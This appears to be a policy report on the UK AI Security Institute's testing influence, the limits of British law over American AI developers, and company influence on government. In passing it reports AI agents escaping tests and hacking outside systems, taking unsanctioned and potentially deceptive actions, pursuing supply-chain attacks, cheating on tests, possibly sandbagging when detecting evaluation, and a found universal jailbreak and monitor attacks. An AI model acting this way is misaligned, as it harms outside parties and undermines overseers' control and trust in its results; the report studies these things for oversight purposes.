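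AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which required OpenAI's cooperation. An ordinary customer should therefore not get the same results. The institute has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other companies' models too.

The institute also tests models on biology. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. The institute found that models could help people design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use to carry genes into cells. Work that used to take weeks might now take days. The institute concluded that some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists were "eroding".

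The institute is clearly good at testing models. But most of these results measure what a model can do, and a developer can't simply repair an ability as it would a flaw, because the skill that lets a model break into a network also helps customers find security holes in their own.

### Fixes before release

Most of the institute's documented effects on products are improvements developers have made to the safeguards that stop people misusing a model's abilities. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, describes joint work with Anthropic, OpenAI and the institute's American counterpart, CAISI. Both companies gave the testers non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

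The institute left the details of the fixes to the companies, which published their own accounts at the same time. OpenAI wrote that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. Some of the reports led OpenAI to change the product or retrain its filters. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. It said it had responded by restructuring its safeguards rather than just blocking that method.

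Anthropic's response is the better evidence of influence, because redesigning a system takes much more work than blocking a single trick. The UK's share of the credit is less clear, since Anthropic described the two governments' testing together. OpenAI described each government's testing separately, and the fastest fix it reported, made within one business day, followed a discovery by CAISI.

Developers also describe outside testing in system cards, the technical documents they publish with new models. These are useful for learning who tested a model and roughly what they found, but less useful for learning what remained unfixed at launch, because the developer decides how much detail to give.

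All this evidence comes from the institute, which wants to show that it is useful, and the companies, which want to show that they are careful. The fixes are probably real, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. It is less clear whether they lasted. Fable 5's safeguards had been through weeks of outside testing, yet Amazon found a way round them within days of the launch.

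The institute has also begun to test the monitors that frontier companies use to watch AI systems inside their own laboratories. It published early lessons from attacking these monitors in July 2026. That month, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which shows why such work is valuable. It could reduce dangers that exist before there is a product to release. But the institute can do it only with a company's help, and it cannot get anything fixed in a model it has not seen, such as those Kelly reported on in September.

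### Delaying or limiting a release

There is no publicly known case of a developer cancelling, postponing or restricting a release because of the institute's findings.

Mythos Preview comes closest to being a case where the institute's testing changed a developer's decision. Anthropic withheld the model because of its hacking ability, which the institute tested, but announced the decision six days before the institute published its results. The institute may have shared its findings privately before then. On the public record, though, Anthropic made the decision and the institute then confirmed there was good reason for it.

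Another possible case came at the end of November, when Anthropic postponed training its next model. Fischer-Nielsen (2026) mentions the decision alongside the institute's warning letter to Burnham in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, an article in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, two days before the announcement. But Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the delay, and the institute could not have tested a model that did not yet exist.

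The lack of a known case is weaker evidence than it may seem. A company that delayed a launch by a week to fix a problem would have no reason to tell anyone, and the institute keeps many of its findings confidential. A long delay to a major model would be harder to hide, because customers, investors and rival companies watch for launches.

CAISI, by contrast, did help to keep Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic had improved its fixes. It could insist on better fixes because the US government could decide when the model went back on sale. Nothing suggests that its testers are better than the institute's. This suggests that expertise and goodwill are not enough, at least when a company has a lot of money at stake.

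### Warnings and advice in Britain

The institute has more obvious influence on its own government. Two days after it published the Mythos results, two ministers told British business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that the most serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models were becoming able to do the same work. The Zero Energy results had a similar effect in December. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the NCSC was telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

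One of the institute's estimates reached both Parliament and the prime minister. In February, the institute estimated internally that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it published the figure in May. In a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) rounded the figure to five months and added that most of the newest models were improving even faster. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute's November letter to Burnham gave both the old estimate of eight months and the new one of under five.

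Ministers therefore hear what the institute finds and repeat it accurately, but the effect on what they do is harder to measure. After the Mythos tests, the institute advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. Any competent security agency would have given the same advice ten years ago, but the tests made it more urgent. That has some value if, for example, a hospital installs an update sooner than it otherwise would have.

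Government spending is a more demanding test of the institute's influence. The October Budget increased spending on biosecurity and AI-powered cyber defence, two subjects on which the institute had been warning ministers. The institute's tests probably strengthened the case for the increase. But many scientists and security officials had given similar warnings, and the government would have had reason to spend more on both without the institute.

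### The letter of 29 November

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. He brought a letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, that had arrived the day before. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham read out two passages and promised to release the whole letter that afternoon.

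In the first passage, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there was evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the second passage, they wrote that they believed "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a third point, that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

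The same day, the Prime Minister's Office announced an AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham. Cabinet committees are small groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one could settle arguments between a department that wants faster growth and one that is worried about security. Also that day, Burnham set out his four principles, gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards, and wrote to the Liaison Committee about AI.

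Other announcements responded to a cyberattack the week before on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the hackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from people getting better at recognising such attacks. Either way, ministers would surely have taken most of these steps without a letter about self-improving AI.

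The timing makes it unlikely that the letter caused even the AI announcements. It reached Burnham on a Sunday and he spoke on the Monday, and a government doesn't design a Cabinet committee, a set of principles and a programme of standards overnight. Burnham told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and the day before the letter arrived he had questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the risks.

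The change had begun by September. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* records Burnham accepting in the Commons that AI posed "risks to national security". That month he also promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and Narayan wrote that the government was examining how its regulatory framework needed to respond. The Budget followed in October and the report by Byrne's committee in November.

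Burnham told MPs that the institute, other leaders and the AI companies had prompted his intervention. He said some people at those companies, which include the American developers, had told him that governments needed to step in.

But the institute had also been briefing ministers all year, and Narayan's September statement included its results. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an October essay for Time magazine, the institute's chief scientist put the chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone at about 50% (Irving, 2026). The directors' letter was worded far more cautiously, but it was a formal warning from the government's own experts, and a prime minister who ignored it would have had to explain himself if something later went wrong.

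The most likely explanation is that the letter gave Burnham an authoritative public reason for a change he had already decided to make, and that the institute's earlier work had helped lead him to that decision. This influence on British policy has so far changed the government's priorities, spending and organisation, but not the law on frontier AI.

### Other governments and the Inspect software

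Evidence that the institute changes policy abroad is thinner. It lists informing allied governments among its tasks, but the briefings are private. Fischer-Nielsen wrote that the institute's letter had raised eyebrows around the world, and that British policy on AI had been laxer than the rest of Europe's. No foreign government is known to have changed a law or halted a model because of the letter, but by early December it had been public for only a few days.

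There is more evidence of governments working together. AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. In July it published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. The Trump administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments the month before, so the British institute may be a useful outlet for American findings. But the administration had little reason to suppress a result that put American models ahead. A joint report criticising an American model would be much stronger evidence of British influence.

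The institute's greatest success abroad may be Inspect, its free testing software. Inspect saves evaluators from building everything themselves and helps them repeat one another's tests. The institute has since added dozens of ready-made tests, as well as tools for isolating AI agents and for searching the long records of what those agents do.

Prominent independent evaluators have adopted Inspect. METR switched to it from its own software. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has used it to compare models, and so has Apollo Research, a London group known for studying deception by AI systems. They had other options, so their choice is good evidence that Inspect is useful.

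The influence the institute has through Inspect, its testing software, is unusually secure. Anyone can copy and change the code, so neither a developer nor the US government can take it away. But Inspect affects how people measure AI systems much more than what they decide to do about the results. A country that tests models with it can still reach its own conclusions about them or ignore the results.

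### How far to trust the results

Confidentiality makes the institute's record hard to judge. Because the work is sensitive, AISI does not publish the full scope of its methods or research aims. It has good reason not to, since a detailed account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help the people they are meant to stop. But outsiders can't compare the number of flaws the institute reported with the number that developers fixed. The unpublished part of the record could include important successes or warnings that companies ignored.

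A test also measures a model at one moment, often under tight limits. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower within weeks of the earlier version failing it, with no new product launch in between. AISI had warned that later versions of the same model could change the institute's estimates. Its testers also found that performance was still improving when the models reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a hostile state with the money to run them for longer could get better results.

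Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed-off test environment. The agent still worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that detects it is in a government laboratory could behave better there than elsewhere, or hide what it can do. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and the institute has compared ten methods of detecting it.

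Cheating, by contrast, raises scores, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get credit for a skill it didn't use. In July the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. The two errors do not cancel out. A falsely low score is probably more dangerous than a falsely high one, because people examine the record when a model does surprisingly well but may simply be relieved when it does badly.

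### The institute's own incident

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that it had lost control of some of the agents it was testing. It said the agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking evaluation. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the tests gave them considerable freedom and involved real outside systems. The institute called some of the behaviour "novel and potentially deceptive" (*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Civil Service World, 2026).

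In his September statement, Narayan named the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported such incidents over the summer. He said that in each case people had set the task and the agent had then worked for hours or days with little or no supervision, deciding how to proceed.

This was embarrassing for a body that advises others on keeping AI under control. It also strengthens one of the arguments in the institute's letter. If specialists who expect trouble can fail to contain today's agents, ordinary companies that give agents access to their systems have good reason to worry.

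The institute did learn something from the failure. On 28 September it published new simulations that tested for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra engaged in these attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. On 23 October the institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during the original incident. AISI deserves credit for publishing these results, because no law required it to and it was holding itself to the openness that Burnham would ask of developers in November.

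The incident could still have reduced the institute's access to models. The institute needs developers to lend it models with the safeguards switched off, and they might reasonably hesitate after it had let agents reach real people. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and acknowledged that there was more to do. News came ten days later that Washington would again let American developers share their unreleased models with the institute.

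## Whether British law can bind developers based in the United States

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Nearly all of those companies are American, so the regulation would work only if British law could bind them. This remains untested because the government has not introduced the bill.

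### The bill Labour promised

The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". That November Kyle said a bill would come within a year and turn the developers' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties.

In February 2025 the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer to align with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. A new session of Parliament opened in May 2026, but still no bill appeared. By September, according to the Guardian, work on compulsory pre-release tests had lapsed.

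The evidence that American pressure caused these delays is weak. The Labour sources were anonymous, and neither government has published a demand from Washington. Ministers had also passed up their first chance to introduce a bill while Joe Biden was president. His administration required developers to report safety tests of their largest models, so it is unlikely to have objected to a British bill on the same subject.

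The delay to the AI bill also had domestic causes. In early 2025 Labour was promoting AI as a source of growth. That spring, peers led by Baroness Kidron repeatedly sent a data bill back to the Commons over the use of copyrighted work to train AI, which gave ministers a reason not to offer Parliament an AI bill to amend as well. Kyle left the technology department in September 2025, and Burnham abolished it ten months later. American pressure probably prolonged a delay that had begun for British reasons. The US government may not have needed to make threats, since ministers could avoid a dispute they expected by not drafting the bill.

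### The clause of October 2026

The government then turned to an existing bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates 2018 rules requiring essential services, such as water and electricity companies, to protect their computer systems and report attacks. The bill entered the Commons in November 2025, left it in June 2026 and reached its committee stage in the Lords in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). It was not an AI law, and in August Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether its definition of a digital service even included chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

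Ministers' plans for the Bill grew quickly that autumn. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament he was considering how the Bill could address AI incidents, near misses and loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised to work through the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. The government tabled its clause a week later, which left little time for this work.

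Smith (2026) gives the most alarming description of the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the online magazine UnHerd. Smith writes that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies "located anywhere in the world", test their systems, make them run their own tests and sanction them if they refused. The powers would apply once an essential service depended on a model. If an energy company or a data centre used a model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" under the Bill.

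Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest measure, tabled on 19 October, to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a clause with a narrow purpose can confer wide powers. But passing the Bill would not by itself oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to do anything. Ministers would still have to make secondary legislation specifying which developers were covered and what they had to hand over.

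The regulations would be hard to write. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, said that compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered, what counted as "frontier" and how the rules defined an incident (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Developers and the US government could lobby over each of these points after the Bill had passed.

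Smith is right that the clause leaves ministers a lot of discretion, and peers had already worried about this elsewhere in the Bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* includes an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, to stop ministers using regulations to change how Parliament scrutinises a code of practice.

Smith's account overstates other points. British regulators could already act against AI companies under data protection and online safety law. The 2018 cyber regulations already cover foreign cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces that serve British customers, so applying cyber rules abroad was not new. Smith also expected 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause, but MPs must approve any change the Lords make to a bill that began in the Commons. On 30 November ministers were still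 promising further amendments, and the Bill had not become law by early December.

Smith does not say how large the sanctions would be. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list new provisions on financial penalties, information and enforcement. As introduced, the Bill capped fines for the most serious breaches at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the regulations on AI used the same scale, a large developer could face a heavier fine than under the EU's AI Act.

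The clause would probably help least with the institute's main work, testing models before launch. A model that no British company uses yet is not supplying an essential service, so its developer could argue that the Bill did not cover it. A regulator might answer that the developer was already a critical supplier because of its older models, and that the new one would soon replace them. The regulations could settle this either way. Unless they explicitly covered unreleased models, the UK could use the law to investigate incidents but would still need a developer's consent for pre-launch testing.

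### Orders to British customers

The government had already proposed a simpler way to put pressure on a foreign supplier. In August it tabled amendments that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, limit their use of its products, or disable and remove those already installed. Ministers adapted these powers from the ones they used to restrict the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in British 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The new powers would apply in circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests" (UK Parliament, amendment list of 26 August).

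An order of this kind does not have to bind anyone in California, because the hospital, data centre or power company that receives it is in the UK and must obey British law, whatever the developer or the US government thinks. According to Martin, ministers would not have to name the supplier in public or even send it a copy of the order. Secrecy would make a public row with Washington less likely, but would also make it harder for a supplier to challenge a mistake.

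The Huawei case is a limited precedent for action against an American developer. The UK banned new Huawei 5G equipment in 2020 after months of American pressure, but ministers using a similar power against an American company would face American objections. Phone companies could also buy equipment from Nokia or Ericsson, whereas a hospital that had to give up one American model would probably replace it with another.

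The orders would also come too late to prevent some harms. They could keep a dangerous model out of the electricity grid, but a criminal could go on using it from abroad. The "last-resort powers" that Alex Sobel's amendment proposed in the Commons had the same limits. In an emergency, ministers could have used them to shut down data centres in Britain, or AI systems running in them, but not those in the United States.

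### How a country reaches a foreign company

A country can regulate a foreign company because the company wants something there, usually customers. The Online Safety Act, for instance, covers foreign websites with significant numbers of British users, and Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue or ask a court to have them blocked.

A law is easier to enforce against a company with staff and property in the country. If a company with a London office refuses to pay a fine, a British court can order the seizure of its bank accounts or equipment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in London. Government departments can also make testing a condition of buying a product, without new legislation.

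A company with no offices or assets in the UK can often ignore a fine. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. American courts do not usually enforce fines imposed by foreign governments, so Ofcom's strongest remaining option was to have the site blocked.

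Large AI developers have more to lose, and they respond to British regulators. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature within days. Other countries were also acting, and two had blocked Grok, so Ofcom's investigation wasn't the only reason for the change. But the case shows that an American company will change an AI product when British law clearly forbids what it is doing.

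Data protection law has had less visible effects. In October the data protection regulator, the ICO, announced that ten of the largest model developers had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the institute about agents that had escaped from tests, but it had not fined any of them or found any in breach.

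In November the ICO, Ofcom and the regulators for competition and finance wrote to ministers about personal AI agents due to launch in the UK. According to KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, they said that existing law applied and that companies should come to them before launching. The letter shows British regulators getting involved before a product goes on sale, though this is quite different from testing a model for its ability to make weapons.

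### What the EU has done with stronger powers

The EU already has the kind of law that Labour promised. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale or have them withdrawn, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

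| | European Commission | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Can it demand a model for testing? | Yes, if the Act covers the model | No, the institute relies on consent |
| Can it keep a frontier model off the market as unsafe? | Yes | No general power |
| Maximum fine under its frontier AI law | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No such law |

The Commission has used these powers cautiously. After Anthropic and OpenAI agents escaped from tests and hacked outside systems, the Commission had by mid-October asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. No fine or sales ban on a frontier developer became public in the first four months.

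The outcome of the investigations may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing done before a product goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers agents that escaped during a test. If they are right, even the EU has little power over what a developer does inside its own laboratory, and a British law with a similar exemption would have the same weakness.

There is better evidence that American developers will accept the Act's ordinary duties. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies could sign to show they were complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it despite the Trump administration's dislike of European technology rules, but Meta refused. Companies that have already written safety reports for the EU could send them to a British regulator with little extra work. A British law that resembled the EU's would therefore be much easier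 to enforce than one with unfamiliar demands.

Frontier AI laws may delay new products. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. The AI Act might explain at most roughly the four-point difference between the EU and the UK, and European privacy and competition laws probably account for some of that.

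Market size also matters. The EU has about 450 million people and the UK about 69 million, so a developer would be more reluctant to leave the EU.

### What the British market is worth to a developer

A developer weighing up whether to obey a British law can compare what it would gain and lose. It should comply if the value of the UK market is greater than the cost of compliance plus any penalty at home. Anthropic is a useful example because a securities filing, reported by Fortune in November, put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion. The other figures here are assumptions:

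- **Annual revenue:** four times the third quarter, or $68 billion.
- **UK share:** 5% of revenue, or $3.4 billion a year.
- **Value of the UK market:** half of that revenue, or $1.7 billion, after the cost of running the models for British customers.
- **Cost of compliance:** $50 million a year for staff, lawyers and extra testing.

If the US government does not object, Anthropic would clearly do better to comply, because it would spend $50 million to protect $1.7 billion. This would be true even if compliance cost ten times as much.

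A fine of 3% of revenue would be $510 million for the third quarter alone and about $2 billion for a full year at that pace. The annual figure is more than the assumed yearly value of the British market, so a company that expected such a fine every year would do better to leave. The value of the British market therefore limits how much pressure any British fine can put on a company that is free to leave.

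Fines based on turnover also lag behind the revenue of companies that grow this fast. The EU calculates its maximum fine from turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $168 million, which is less than one day's revenue at the 2026 rate.

If the UK provided 5% of its revenue, Anthropic would stop complying with British law once the expected US penalty for compliance passed $1.65 billion. The US government could impose a loss of that size by ordering the company to take all its models offline for 18 days, assuming that Anthropic kept half of its revenue in every market.

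| Assumed UK share of revenue | Yearly value of UK market | Days offline worldwide that would outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.68 billion | 7 |
| 5% | $1.7 billion | 18 |
| 10% | $3.4 billion | 36 |

In June, a US government order took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. The order covered only Anthropic's two newest models, and the company kept selling older ones, so it lost much less than the table implies. But the US government has shown that it will impose a shutdown of about this length. If the UK's share of revenue doubled to 10%, a full shutdown would have to last more than 36 days to cost more than losing the British market.

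The example probably overstates Britain's leverage. A developer can keep selling its older models there and hold back only the newest, instead of obeying the law or leaving the market. It would then lose only the British customers who switched to a rival. If the law made every developer submit its models for testing, rivals might hold back their newest models too, and customers would have no better model to switch to.

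However, leaving the UK would harm a company in ways the figures don't show. It would disrupt the company's London staff and might alarm customers in other countries that were considering similar laws. Investors might also ask what the British testers would have found.

### How the United States might retaliate

The US government could also punish the UK itself. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations burdened American companies. Four months later he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. American pressure doesn't always work, though. The UK, which depends far less on American trade than Canada does, has kept its own tax despite the threat of a "big tariff".

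The Online Safety Act has survived similar pressure. During the Grok dispute, a State Department official warned that nothing was "off the table" if the UK banned X. The UK had not banned X by the time it changed the product, so it is unclear whether the threat was serious.

The US suspension of the Tech Prosperity Deal was a less dramatic kind of retaliation. It broke no treaty, because the deal was not legally binding. Promises like these are easy to withdraw, so the US can readily threaten to do so. They are also worth less to the UK than a binding agreement, so ministers should be less willing to give up a law to keep them.

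An AI testing law would give the US government less financial reason to retaliate than the digital services tax does. The tax takes about £800 million a year, whereas testing might cost each developer tens of millions. But a British order to halt a launch could cost a company far more than the tax, and the US government might see it as interference in American security. Compulsory incident reports would probably provoke the least opposition, since Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents.

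The UK would be most exposed if it acted alone against one company. A rule that applied equally to Google, DeepSeek and any future British developer would be harder to portray as an attack on American business. It would still fall mainly on American companies, because they make most of the models, and the US has objected to the digital services tax on the same grounds.

### If American law forbids what British law requires

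A British law could help an American developer that wanted to cooperate with the AI Security Institute, even if the UK never fined anyone. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold models back from the institute, no published American law required them to agree. If a British statute had required them to submit the models, they would have had a good reason to refuse the request, and the US government would have had to issue a formal order to stop them.

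If the US government had issued such an order, the developer would have had to break one country's law. An English court can order a company to produce documents even when foreign law forbids it, although the court will consider how likely the company is to face prosecution abroad. The company's executives would also consider that risk, because deliberately breaking American export controls can lead to 20 years in prison and they mostly live in the United States. In June Anthropic obeyed the American order within hours, even though export specialists doubted the order was lawful. It would almost certainly obey such an order again even if doing so broke British law.

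The UK has used this tactic against the United States. In 1980 Parliament passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act, largely because the United States was applying its competition law to British businesses. The Act lets ministers forbid British companies to comply with foreign orders that harm British trade. The US government could justify blocking British tests of American models on much the same grounds.

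Britain's dispute with Apple shows how such a conflict can end. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users outside the UK. The next month Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers instead of weakening it for everyone. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times later reported that the Home Office had issued a new order covering only British users.

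The UK apparently had to give up the worldwide part of its demand in the Apple dispute, though it did not lose outright. That compromise would not work for pre-release testing. Apple can treat British users' data differently from everyone else's, but a frontier model has no British part that the institute could test separately. If a developer withdrew its product from the UK, as Apple first did, British customers would lose the model and the institute would still not have tested it.

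The two governments have resolved one such conflict. American law used to stop companies such as Google from giving the contents of users' messages directly to British police, even when a British court had ordered it. An agreement that took effect in October 2022 removed that restriction for investigations of serious crime. A similar agreement on AI could let developers comply with a British demand for an unreleased model without breaking American law. But the data agreement took years to negotiate, and the US wanted British help with its own investigations in return.

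## Company influence on the British government and the institute

A law that can bind American developers is of little use if ministers don't want to enforce it. Ministers also buy software from those developers for the civil service and ask them to invest in Britain. Critics therefore worry about regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the companies it should oversee.

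Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation, seldom involves bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that capture is common because a rule can matter enormously to a few companies and only slightly to each member of the public, so the companies work much harder to influence it. Officials may also come to depend on an industry for their knowledge of it. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the American aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work because they knew the aircraft best. This could go wrong even if nobody at the regulator valued Boeing's profits above passengers' lives.

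*Regulatory capacity capture* (Neudert, 2023) applied the idea of capture to the UK's online safety regime. The word "capacity" is useful for the AI Security Institute too, because companies could influence what the institute is able to learn and how it reports the results, even though it has no licences to grant or rules to relax. Companies could separately try to influence ministers, who decide whether there will be any rules.

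### Customer, promoter and tester

The government signed memoranda of understanding with three developers in 2025. Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the one with Anthropic on 13 February (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, 2025), a day before Kyle announced the institute's new name. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported both events. Memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed in July (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, 2025) and December (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities*, 2025).

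| Company | Public services | Investment and growth | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explore AI tools to improve "how UK citizens access government information and services online" | Support start-ups and universities; explore "securing the supply chain for advanced AI" | Continue studying "capabilities and security risks" with the institute |
| OpenAI | Find uses of AI "to help civil servants work more efficiently" | Explore taking part in AI Growth Zones, the government's sites for data centres | Possibly set up a "new technical information sharing programme" |
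| Google DeepMind | Explore a "Gemini for Government" and develop a Gemini based on England's national curriculum | Help launch automated laboratories | Give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" |

None of the memoranda is legally binding. The government mostly promised to explore and collaborate, and it did not promise anyone a contract. The Google DeepMind memorandum, which runs for 36 months, covers this point in the most detail. It says that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company when it competes for public work, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest over future purchases. The two earlier memoranda have only a short disclaimer about procurement. The difference may be because DSIT had become more cautious by December or because Google's lawyers were more cautious.

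All three memoranda cover both public services and safety research. A department that hopes to get a new schools product and priority access from a company has a reason not to annoy it. But as a large customer, the government also has some bargaining power, and it may have found it easier to ask for access to models as part of a wider deal.

Anthropic won paid government work after signing its memorandum. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) reports that officials discussed AI agents for public services with the company in mid-December 2024, two months before the memorandum. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic said the project built on the memorandum. The non-binding agreement evidently had some commercial value, though this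 doesn't show that the competition was unfair.

DSIT was then both Anthropic's customer and the institute's parent department. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in 2026 did little to separate the two roles, because the Cabinet Office is one of the government's biggest buyers of AI.

The government also promotes the industry. When it announced the Google DeepMind agreement, DSIT (2025) credited the Tech Prosperity Deal with helping to secure £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in a single month. A department that promotes investment will be wary of deterring investors. In March 2026 an MP asked about the effect of concentrating partnerships among a few large American companies. Narayan replied that the government wanted its partnerships to benefit British AI companies and build the country's long-term capability.

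### How much money is involved

*UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026) lists 2,224 AI contracts, worth £5.2 billion, that the public sector awarded between January 2018 and October 2026. American suppliers won £2.28 billion and British ones just under £2.2 billion. Microsoft won the most, £1.03 billion, nearly all of it for a Met Office supercomputer in 2021. Palantir, an American data company, came second with £670 million.

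OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the ten largest suppliers, the smallest of which won £111 million. The state may spend more on their models than this suggests, because Piggott's figures depend on a keyword search of contract notices and other suppliers can build the models into their own products. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, for example, describes Redbox, a civil service tool for summarising documents that ran on models from all three. Even so, British contracts are a tiny part of the revenue of a company like Anthropic. The state's dependence is probably the greater concern, because the more work officials do with these models, the more disruptive it would be to fall out with the companies that own them.

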